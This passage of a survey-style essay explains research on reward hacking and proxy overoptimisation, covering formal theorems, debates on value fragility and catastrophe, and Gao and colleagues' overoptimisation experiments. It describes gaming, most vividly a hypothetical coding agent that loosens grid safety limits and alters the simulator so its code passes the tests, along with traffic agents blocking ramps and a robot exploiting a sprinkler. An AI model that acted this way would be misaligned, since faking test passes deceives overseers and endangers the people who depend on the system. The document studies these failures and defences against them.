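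Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Once we know that optimisation drives a feature to its minimum, the condition adds only that this outcome is worse than the starting point. Neth defends it by arguing that the present world is already somewhat well-rounded. That seems plausible for a base policy too, if its ordinary answers are moderately clear, accurate and polite, but someone would have to check it for each neglected quality.

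A bigger limitation for learned reward models is that the theorem requires the proxy to ignore a feature completely, while a reward model may well give a quality too little weight instead of none. If the proxy in Neth's example were x + 0.1y, the optimum would be x = 4.18 and y = 0.86, with a true utility of 5.05. With x + 0.5y, true utility would be 6.47, close to the best possible. Undervaluing y is therefore much less harmful in this example than leaving it out. The theorem also covers only the end of optimisation, so it gives no estimate of how soon any loss appears.

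Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an optimiser can safely use an incomplete proxy if it holds the ignored features fixed. Under further assumptions, people can reach the best state by repeatedly changing which features the proxy includes while the optimiser holds the others fixed. Neth replies that this requires measuring every feature and knowing how much each currently matters, and that people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

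### Why nearly every proxy misranks some policies

A proxy can also rank policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the other two. If the proxy also counts the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms, but it scores some sets equally that the owner values differently.

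That second proxy is safe only if the robot has to choose a definite list of rooms. If it can randomise, the proxy is hackable because it can rank a worse policy higher. Always cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the owner's standard. Cleaning the attic and kitchen 90% of the time, and nothing otherwise, scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.8 by the owner's standard.

Their theorem for randomised policies shows that, constant rewards aside, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in exactly the same order as the true reward. This still holds if we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones. The theorem requires only that the set of policies leave room for small changes of probability in every direction, and both of these sets do.

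*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mainly about errors in an agent's model of its environment, offers a geometric explanation. At any policy, the proxy and the true reward each have a direction of change in which they rise fastest. If these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If they are the same at every policy, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

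When the list of policies is finite, small changes to a policy are no longer possible, and more proxies become safe. Skalse and colleagues proved that any true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. To construct one, they gradually adjust the true reward's values until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. The two policies tie at that point, so the resulting proxy doesn't reverse the true reward's ordering of any pair.

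*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original theorem lacked, which is that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each situation. If they all lie on one line, any non-constant reward ranks the policies in one order or its exact reverse, so the intermediate case doesn't exist. Even the corrected theorem only guarantees that a safe proxy exists, and it gives no reason to think that training on human comparisons would produce one.

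A proxy can be hackable without usually being hacked. The definition counts losses too small or too remote to matter. It also counts excellent behaviour that scores badly, which a search for high scores would seldom find. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They do worry about simple good behaviours with low scores, because training might pass through these early on. Developers would then trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true reward.

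As a rough illustration, suppose the two rewards' directions of steepest increase are 5 degrees apart and small changes are equally likely in every direction. Then about 3% (5 in 180) of the changes that raise the proxy lower the true reward. At 60 degrees, a third do. An optimiser doesn't choose directions at random, though. If it follows the proxy's steepest direction, a small step raises the true reward whenever the angle is below 90 degrees.

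Skalse and colleagues accept that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", but they conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Whether optimisation does harm also depends on the route it takes through the available policies.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trace the decline to the limits on what a policy can do. They represent each policy's visit counts as a point in space. The possible points form a solid with flat sides and deterministic policies at its corners, and each reward corresponds to a fixed direction in the same space. The angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree, after removing any part that cannot affect the ranking of policies.

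A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose a chatbot receives simple and hard questions equally often and can answer each briefly or at length. Let x be the share of simple questions that get long answers and y the share of hard ones that do. The proxy rewards long answers equally for both kinds of question, so it is x + y. The true reward is y − x/2, because long answers help with hard questions but annoy users with simple ones. The angle between the two reward vectors is about 72 degrees.

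Optimisation starts at x = 0.1 and y = 0.7, where the true reward is 0.65. The proxy rises fastest when both shares increase equally. By the time every hard question gets a long answer, x is 0.4 and the true reward is 0.8. From there, y cannot rise further, so only giving long answers to more simple questions can increase the proxy. At x = 1, the true reward has fallen to 0.5.

The same thing can happen in any number of dimensions. Away from the sides of the solid, steepest ascent moves straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a side, it turns and slides along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The path turns again at later sides. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each stretch of the path gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before. Later stretches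 therefore point less in the proxy's direction, which is why a decline in true reward becomes more likely as optimisation continues. A decline is not inevitable, though. If long answers also helped slightly with simple questions, so that the true reward was y + x/2, it would keep rising to the end.

This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the developers know that the angle is at most θ. They should stop before the first stretch on which

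proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

At least one candidate true reward within the angle θ would fall along that stretch exactly when the ratio is below this threshold. In the chatbot example, the threshold is sin 72°, which is 0.95. The first stretch gains proxy reward at the full rate, a ratio of 1, but the ratio for the second is only 0.71, so the rule stops at the turn, where the true reward is 0.8.

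The rule can be too cautious. If the true reward were y + x/2 but the developers knew only that the angle was at most 72 degrees, they would stop at a true reward of 1.2 when they could have reached 1.5.

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas on 30,400 cases in small simulated worlds, including grids, random environments and branching trees. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made proxies by blending the two in different proportions. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every decline, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment's type and size.

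The 19.3% is not an estimate for reward models, because nobody trained these proxies on judgements and the share depends on how many of the blends were close to the true reward. It also counts any drop, however small, even if the policy still ended up better than it started. The result shows that declines are fairly common even when nobody designed the proxy to fail, though most of these imperfect proxies caused none. The stopping rule would be hard to apply to a language model, since developers would need to estimate visit counts over an enormous number of partial texts and find a reliable bound on the angle.

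A small error in the reward can also move the optimum to a very different policy and do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can stay at a stepping stone or move on to a very valuable goal, after which it must spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy reward at the stepping stone is one-twentieth of that at the goal, and the agent can be at the goal for only one step in 1,000, then staying at the stepping stone yields 50 times as much proxy reward on average. The best policy for the proxy therefore never reaches the goal.

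### Proxies that are reliable only near the base policy

Developers choose proxies that seem to work on behaviour they have seen, so the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* requires a positive correlation, r, between the proxy and the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Average speed is such a proxy in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when cars drive as people normally do. A policy trained to maximise average speed made self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

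A high correlation cannot rule this out, because it is an average over the base policy's behaviour. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so a mistake about that case barely affects r. The correlation does, however, limit how much damage a policy can do while it stays close to the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

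true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the optimised policy's behaviour, minus 1. The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond this must come from the true reward.

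With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations at χ² = 4 guarantees a true gain of at least 1. At χ² = 25, even a proxy gain of 2.5 does not guarantee any true gain, because the lower bound is −0.6.

Under best-of-n, χ² is at most about (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), and the correlation the bound requires rises quickly with n. If scores are normally distributed, guaranteeing an improvement requires a correlation above 0.62 for best-of-8, 0.91 for best-of-64 and 0.99 for best-of-1,000. These thresholds are for the worst case over every kind of error with the given correlation. If the errors are normal and independent of quality, selection improves the true reward at any of these values of n.

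Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective by subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. In their theory, the multiple is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. Like Rényi divergence, χ² gives large probability ratios more weight than KL divergence does. For example, the policy that exploited heavy tails with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats has a χ² of about 100,000.

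They also replace the usual RLHF penalty, which compares the probabilities of actions one situation at a time, with one that compares occupancy measures. These record how often a policy takes each action in each situation over a whole run. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy looked similar to it action by action, but the small differences added up and pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot whose whole answer counts as one action, but they differ for systems that act over many steps.

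The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in each of five environments. The tomato world is a small grid in which a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. In the chatbot experiment, the true reward is a gold model's score.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
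| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, all five policies ended up worse than the base policy. This doesn't show how often such failures occur in general, because the five cases were mostly known examples of reward hacking and only the chatbot's proxy was a learned reward model. The new penalty had its clearest advantage in the glucose and tomato environments. For the chatbot, the advantage was small compared with the variation between runs.

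The penalised results are also somewhat optimistic. For each method, the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which developers would not normally be able to measure. They would also have to estimate r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses another weakness of Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which is that it optimises against one fixed proxy. Its own method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward consistent with a given correlation, and the paper reports better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across several environments.

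## Arguments that almost any fixed objective ends badly, and the replies

The harm from neglecting a feature depends on how much people need it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could be disastrous, argues that human value is fragile because several of its parts are each so important that losing any one would leave almost nothing of worth.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is boredom. A powerful AI that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might work out the best possible experience and then replay it for ever. If its objective counted the feeling of discovery but not whether anyone had discovered anything, it could produce the feeling alone. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would do this much damage, but not that every omission would. He also accepts that a good future could be very strange. He argues that good things exist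 because something aims at them, and that the futures people would value are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

### Learned objectives and the argument from faces

These examples involve a list of values with an item missing, as if someone had written the objective by hand. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, replies that machine learning tends to make milder mistakes. Someone describing a face in words might forget the nostrils, but a model trained on photographs would not, and most of the faces it generated would look right. Grace expects a learned model of human values to have similarly mild flaws.

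Grace also doubts that a small error has to be catastrophic. A future shaped by slightly wrong values might still be wonderful, though not the best possible. Companies and political systems already pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and laws and social pressure keep them roughly in check. Unless an AI took control suddenly, she argues, the outcome would depend on whether people could correct its errors faster than its influence grew.

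Generating a typical face is a different task from finding the highest-scoring one, which weakens the comparison with faces. A face generator roughly reproduces the frequencies in its training photographs, so if one image in a million is badly wrong, a user sees one about that often. But a search for the highest "face" score could return that image every time if the scorer overrates it. When researchers adjust an image pixel by pixel to activate part of an image-recognition network as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and nonsensical patterns, even if the network handles ordinary photographs well. Good generated faces are therefore much stronger evidence about outputs near the base policy than about the highest-scoring outputs.

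Optimising a proxy does little harm if its error is small on every output. Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward by at most ε everywhere. In the worst case, it scores the best output ε too low and another output ε too high, so the output with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best. With ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even unlimited optimisation loses no more than 0.2. Optimisation can therefore end badly only if the error is large on some outputs, and training data can reveal such an error only where they contain examples. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, adds that nobody knows how to measure "slightly wrong". Two descriptions of a good future may seem similar to a person but be far apart in a model's internal representation.

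### How hard the agent searches

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the popular version of the fragility argument leaves out a step. In Turner's view, a slightly wrong objective ruins the future only if someone gives it to an agent that searches all possible plans for the highest-scoring one, and then lets the agent run. Turner treats fragility as how much the outcome changes when the objective changes a little, which depends on the agent and the society around it as well as on the objective.

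Turner's alternative to a full maximiser is a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction of some ordinary distribution of plans. If it uses the top 1%, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. A one-in-a-billion disaster then has a probability of at most one in ten million, however high its proxy score. A maximiser with the same proxy would always choose the disaster if it scored highest.

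Turner reads Yudkowsky's original claim more narrowly than its popular version, as only the claim that a good future needs something to steer it towards human values, whether people, an AI or both. He defends this narrower claim, and proved that in a standard model of decision-making, an agent that is maximally uncertain about the true goal cannot guarantee more than half of the value it could have achieved. But this result has little bearing on a reward model, which has at least some information about what people want.

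The philosopher Joe Carlsmith restates fragility as the claim that if any two agents' values differ slightly, even after careful reflection, a future optimised very hard for one agent's values will be poor by the other's. He finds clear exceptions. An agent that wants at least one paperclip is happy with a future optimised by an agent that wants as many as possible. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would not object much to a lifeless universe full of paperclips. An AI that also cared a little about what people wanted could leave them a good future while giving up little, especially if it needed few resources to satisfy most of its other goals.

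Carlsmith also suspects that the popular paperclip example biases the debate, because wanting paperclips is not a slight departure from human values. He suggests considering an AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. In most situations it would behave much like an AI with the right ideas, but strong optimisation can take it to situations where the two sets of ideas recommend very different things. He considers it an open problem how strong the optimisation must be for this to happen. He is less hopeful about dividing power among several AIs, because a universe split between paperclips and staples is no better for people than one full of paperclips.

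### A lower bound on what a safe proxy must contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026, formalises the worry as a theorem. In its setup, designers give an agent a proxy reward that depends only on the outcome, meaning the complete history of what happens. The paper calls such rewards consequentialist, in contrast to rewards that score the agent's actions directly, such as those for imitating a person. The agent learns exactly how its environment works, then follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1.

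The paper defines catastrophe using two reference values. The contemporary value is the best average true reward of any policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of what the designers want. A robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. The primordial value is the best average true reward from fully optimising an objective that reflects no such knowledge. A supremely capable robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The catastrophe threshold can be anywhere from the primordial value plus half a standard deviation to the contemporary value.

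One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its proxy objective rewards fewer outages and success in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Only a competent agent could do this, since one that took random actions would struggle to get a single change accepted.

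The theorem gives the minimum amount of information, in bits, that the proxy must carry about the true reward if average performance is to reach the threshold:

bits ≥ d(T ‖ u) / a

d(T ‖ u) = T · log₂(T/u) + (1 − T) · log₂((1 − T)/(1 − u))

Here T is the threshold and u is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. The numerator is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities T and u, respectively. The denominator, a, is the greatest expected attainability of any outcome. An outcome's expected attainability is the probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about by trying, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

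The proof is easiest to follow in the paper's simple case, where every outcome is either safe (true reward 1) or unsafe (true reward 0). A share u of outcomes is safe and a share a is attainable. Whether an outcome is safe is independent of whether it is attainable and of whether other outcomes are safe. The share of policies that lead to safe outcomes is assumed to be larger than u, so a policy chosen at random does better on average than an outcome chosen at random.

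Suppose that a is one in a million. Attainability then works as if someone had dealt all the outcomes at random into a million piles and drawn one, and only the outcomes in that pile were attainable. The agent picks the outcome in that pile with the highest proxy reward. Since the designers must choose the proxy before the draw, a threshold of 0.5 requires that a safe outcome have the highest proxy reward in about half the piles.

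If the proxy carries no information, the top outcome of a pile is safe with probability u. Raising that probability to T takes at least d(T ‖ u) bits about the pile. The outcomes are independent, so what the designers convey about one pile doesn't help with another, and the bits add up over all 1/a piles. Concentrating on some piles doesn't reduce the total number of bits needed for the same average probability, because KL divergence is convex.

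With T = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the numerator is 2.82 − 0.49, or 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a million piles gives about 2.3 million bits.

### When the bound becomes prohibitive

That is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. A choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, so if comparisons were the only source of information, the designers would need at least 2.3 million of them. Collecting that many, 36 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected for their summary scorer, would be expensive but possible.

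The requirement is proportional to 1/a. If the most attainable outcome had a chance of one in 10^15, the proxy would need nearly 300 terabytes. The uninformed value u matters much less because it enters through a logarithm. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the numerator only from 2.3 to 5.6 bits.

The paper's own estimate for a coding agent is far larger. The paper suggests that specifying one outcome, with all its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. A million outcomes at one terabyte each come to 8 × 10^18 bits. That is more than three trillion times the figure in the worked example, although both assume an attainability of about one in a million.

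The whole difference comes from the numerator, and the estimate of it looks weak. The numerator depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 7 bits, however long its full description is. For the numerator to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, u would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. This might be realistic if almost every conceivable history is junk, just as almost every string of 48 tokens is gibberish. But the paper doesn't estimate what share is junk, so its "terabytes" are closer to an illustration than a calculation.

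Because the bound depends on the most attainable outcome, a single easily attained outcome can also lower it. If an informed agent could bring about one particular outcome half the time, the bound in the worked example would be only 4.7 bits. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe proxy is hard to find, although finding one could still be hard.

### What the theorem assumes about learning

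The proof relies mainly on outcomes being independent. For the summary scorer, suppose an outcome is a post together with its summary. The system can write any summary but can't choose the post, so an outcome's attainability is the probability of its post. With a million equally likely posts, the theorem requires separate information for each one. That would be right if good summaries of different posts had nothing in common.

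Real scorers do generalise. Stiennon and colleagues' scorer usually gave the improved version of an edited summary a higher score, whereas under full independence a scorer would do no better than chance on summaries outside its training data.

The paper's second theorem allows for some generalisation by sorting outcomes into known groups, with the same true reward throughout each group and independent rewards in different groups. The formula stays the same except that *a* becomes the greatest expected attainability of any group, meaning the chance that an informed agent could reach some outcome in it. Larger groups should be easier to reach, which would lower the bound.

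The paper argues that this hardly helps in the coding example, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme version of this assumption, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, so a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. But people would value two histories of the energy grid equally if they differed only in one temperature reading, and at most one of those histories can happen, since the agent doesn't control the weather. If a group instead contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, then at least one is attainable 63% of the time, and the bound in the worked example falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

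The truth presumably lies between these extremes and may differ from one system to another. Independence is a poor description of summaries of ordinary Reddit posts. It is more plausible for a very capable agent that can bring about situations unlike anything in the training data, where past judgements may be a poor guide to what people would think.

### Full optimisation and fixed rewards

The agent in the theorem knows its environment perfectly and always finds the best policy for the proxy. Experiments are needed to show whether training comes close to this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* points out that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. The deployed system does not explicitly optimise anything, but the paper leaves open whether it might behave as if it did.

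An even more important condition is that the designers specify the reward once, before the agent learns about the environment. In the simple case, they must therefore prepare for a million piles, although the agent will face only one. If they could wait until they knew which pile was attainable, they would need about 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. The paper accepts that designers can usually patch a reward function after identifying a particular failure, but argues that there are too many possible failures to exclude them all in advance.

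It therefore suggests updating the reward continually. People could give feedback as they watch the agent act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. This is close to Grace's point about the speed of correction and has the same limit, since feedback on a failure is useful only if people can still act on it. They normally can with a chatbot, but a single failure by an agent in charge of a power grid might leave them unable to.

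### Why a little optimisation can still help

The paper also proves that a very poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. However few bits the designers can convey, some proxy within that limit, optimised with some positive strength, gives an average true reward above the contemporary value. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

The objective is the familiar one of maximising proxy reward minus a KL penalty. Here the base policy is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and λ, the strength of optimisation, corresponds to 1/β in RLHF. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. At λ = 0 the agent simply follows the base policy. As λ starts to rise, the average true reward initially grows at the rate

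η × average variance of true value among the uninformed policies

This is positive as long as some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. For example, suppose there are two policies, one with a true reward of 1 and the other with 0, and a coin toss decides which is which. The base policy then averages 0.5. If η = 0.1 and the noise has a variance of 1, the proxy carries less than 0.004 bits of information about the true reward, but the average true reward still initially rises by 0.025 per unit of λ.

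This fits the earlier results for normally distributed errors that are independent of quality, where selection also helps. But the guarantee is weaker than the name suggests. The theorem shows that some suitable proxy exists, and the one in the proof differs from the true reward only by unbiased noise. Optimising a scorer that consistently overrated padding might lower the true reward from the start. The theorem also doesn't locate the best λ, so developers who wanted to stop there would have to find it by measurement.

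### A scale for catastrophe

In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticise a definition of catastrophe they had used in an early version of their March paper. That definition relied on what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They now consider it problematic because it makes sense only if such an agent would do great damage, which depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious.

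Their new scale has two fixed points. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. The orthogonal value is the average true reward of a history that has nothing to do with human preferences. To make this precise, they take the probability distribution over histories that the shortest computer program can describe, and draw a history from it independently of the true reward. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

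V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value)

This η is unrelated to the multiple of the true reward in Goldilocks' Law. At η = 0, the condition covers any outcome no better than leaving the agent switched off, such as a robot knocking over a vase. At η = 1, it covers only outcomes that lose everything that separates the present course of events from a meaningless one.

In the toy example, the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, with one square that people want to be near and another that they want to avoid. People have already moved close to the good square and continue to approach it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from further progress. The orthogonal value is zero because an unrelated history is as likely to be near the bad square as the good one. An agent that brought the value down to 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

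To illustrate this loss, suppose that a player of the computer game Minecraft has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion blocks, each of one of 440 types. A very short program can describe the distribution that makes every arrangement of blocks equally likely. A random arrangement will almost certainly contain neither a city the player would want nor the one the player would most detest, such as a city built entirely in the shape of giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but well above the worst possible value, which only a malicious agent would aim for. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that other equally simple distributions are just as bad, because a program would need more symbols to describe anything the player wants.

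They also observe that human preferences were shaped by the world people evolved in. For example, people need oxygen because they evolved on Earth, where it is available. This casts some doubt on the theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable. If people tend to want things that their world can provide, acceptable outcomes may be easier to reach than the theorem implies.

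The new definition includes no estimate of how often a flawed objective would lead to catastrophe. On its scale, a summariser that wrote "and" forty times would fall only slightly below the baseline, like the robot that knocks over a vase.

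## Experiments in which a larger reward model stands in for people

The proofs and arguments don't establish how soon or how far the true reward falls under optimisation against an ordinary reward model. Gao and colleagues measured this with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a version of GPT-3, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy using best-of-n or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

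They shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged zero and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A policy with an average gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation better than the base policy.

With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the average gold score R:

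best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 samples. It then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, which is better evidence than a close fit to results they already had. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure, because they picked it after trying several alternatives and it can't hold for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

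The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 chose one about a pothole, which scored 0.55. The proxy score rose or stayed level throughout.

### How long the gain lasts after the peak

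The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. It returns to zero at d = α/β, twice that distance. Since KL divergence is the square of d, the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1. It falls to zero when log d = α/β. At that point, d is e times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The table shows the remaining gain as a share of the peak gain.

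| KL divergence relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Same | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

A negative figure means the policy has become worse than the base policy. Both curves are fairly flat around the peak, so a developer who overshoots it by a factor of two loses less than a fifth of the gain.

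In terms of effort, reinforcement learning is the more dangerous method, although the table makes best-of-n look worse. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows like log n, so quadrupling it requires raising the number of samples to roughly the fourth power. If the gold score peaked at 100 samples, the gain would last until about 5 million. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which makes d roughly proportional to the number of steps. A run that peaked after 1,000 steps would be back at the base policy's level after about 2,700. These figures assume that the curves hold that far beyond the peak.

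The exact formula has little effect on how far past the peak the gain falls to zero. Gao and colleagues also tried d(α − βd^γ), which is the best-of-n formula when γ = 1 and approaches the logarithmic one as γ shrinks towards zero. For this family, the gain falls to zero at (1 + γ)^(2/γ) times the KL divergence of the peak, and this multiplier stays between 4 and 7.4 for any γ between 0 and 1.

Theory explains the rising part of the curve. Suppose that a policy reweights outputs by e^(t·score) with a small t. The average true reward rises by t times the covariance of score and true reward, while the KL divergence is about t²/2 times the variance of the score. Eliminating t gives

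gain ≈ √2 · (correlation of score and true reward) · (standard deviation of true reward) · √KL

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) derives the next term, which is proportional to KL. The sum then has the same form as the best-of-n curve. Including this term improved predictions of human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, but the experiments covered only divergences of up to 0.1 nats, about half that of best-of-2. A negative second term in that range means the gain is starting to level off, but doesn't show that it will later reverse.

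### What delays the fall

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β was lower for larger ones. The ratio α/β appears in an exponent, so a small reduction in β can have a large effect. If α were three times β, the gold score would peak at 55 nats. Lowering β by 10% would move the peak to 106 nats and raise the peak gain by about a quarter.

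More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on test comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data.

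Later work casts doubt on this. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better story, and others chose directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with the direct judges reached higher gold ratings. In one pair of runs, the policy trained with the direct judge peaked at a rating of 961, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501.

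This result may partly reflect the choice of gold judge. That judge also answered without reasoning, so the direct judges may have resembled it in ways that the agreement figures don't capture. Raychev and colleagues treat the ranking as conditional on their gold judge, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

Making the policy larger had little effect on overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using a weaker model as the training judge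 and a panel of three stronger ones as the reference. All three policies ended with similar scores from the training judge, but the larger ones scored higher with the panel. By the end of training, the panel's scores had fallen between 0.45% and 1.81% from their peak, so overoptimisation occurred at every size but was slight.

Overoptimisation can be much worse with a similar kind of scorer. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a judge graded answers against a list of criteria. On a separate set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps, then fell to about 28% while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

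In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. The penalised runs had higher proxy scores at the same divergence, which means they exploited the proxy more. In a forum discussion of the paper, Leo Gao guessed that this was because they needed more training steps to reach that divergence, and was less confident in this result than in the others because it was sensitive to training settings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the opposite rule, that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence. The effect probably depends on the set-up.

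At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning had lower gold scores than best-of-n at first but eventually reached a higher peak.

### Why the gold score falls

Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality cannot explain the fall in true reward, because with such errors a higher score always predicts a higher true reward. Small, bounded, independent errors cannot explain it either if the true reward is normally distributed. Independent errors with heavy tails could explain a fall under best-of-n, but not a fall below the base policy's level.

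The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between its slope and α as regressional error. They interpret the β term mainly as extremal error, which would explain why β shrank as proxies became larger and presumably generalised better.

The interpretation is plausible, but the curves can't confirm it, because errors that vary more among bad outputs than among good ones also produce a rise and fall, even if optimisation never reaches outputs unfamiliar to the reward model. When a reader in the forum discussion doubted that the mechanisms separate so neatly, leogao replied that the simplest kind of regressional error is separate, but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

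### The same curve without a separate reward model

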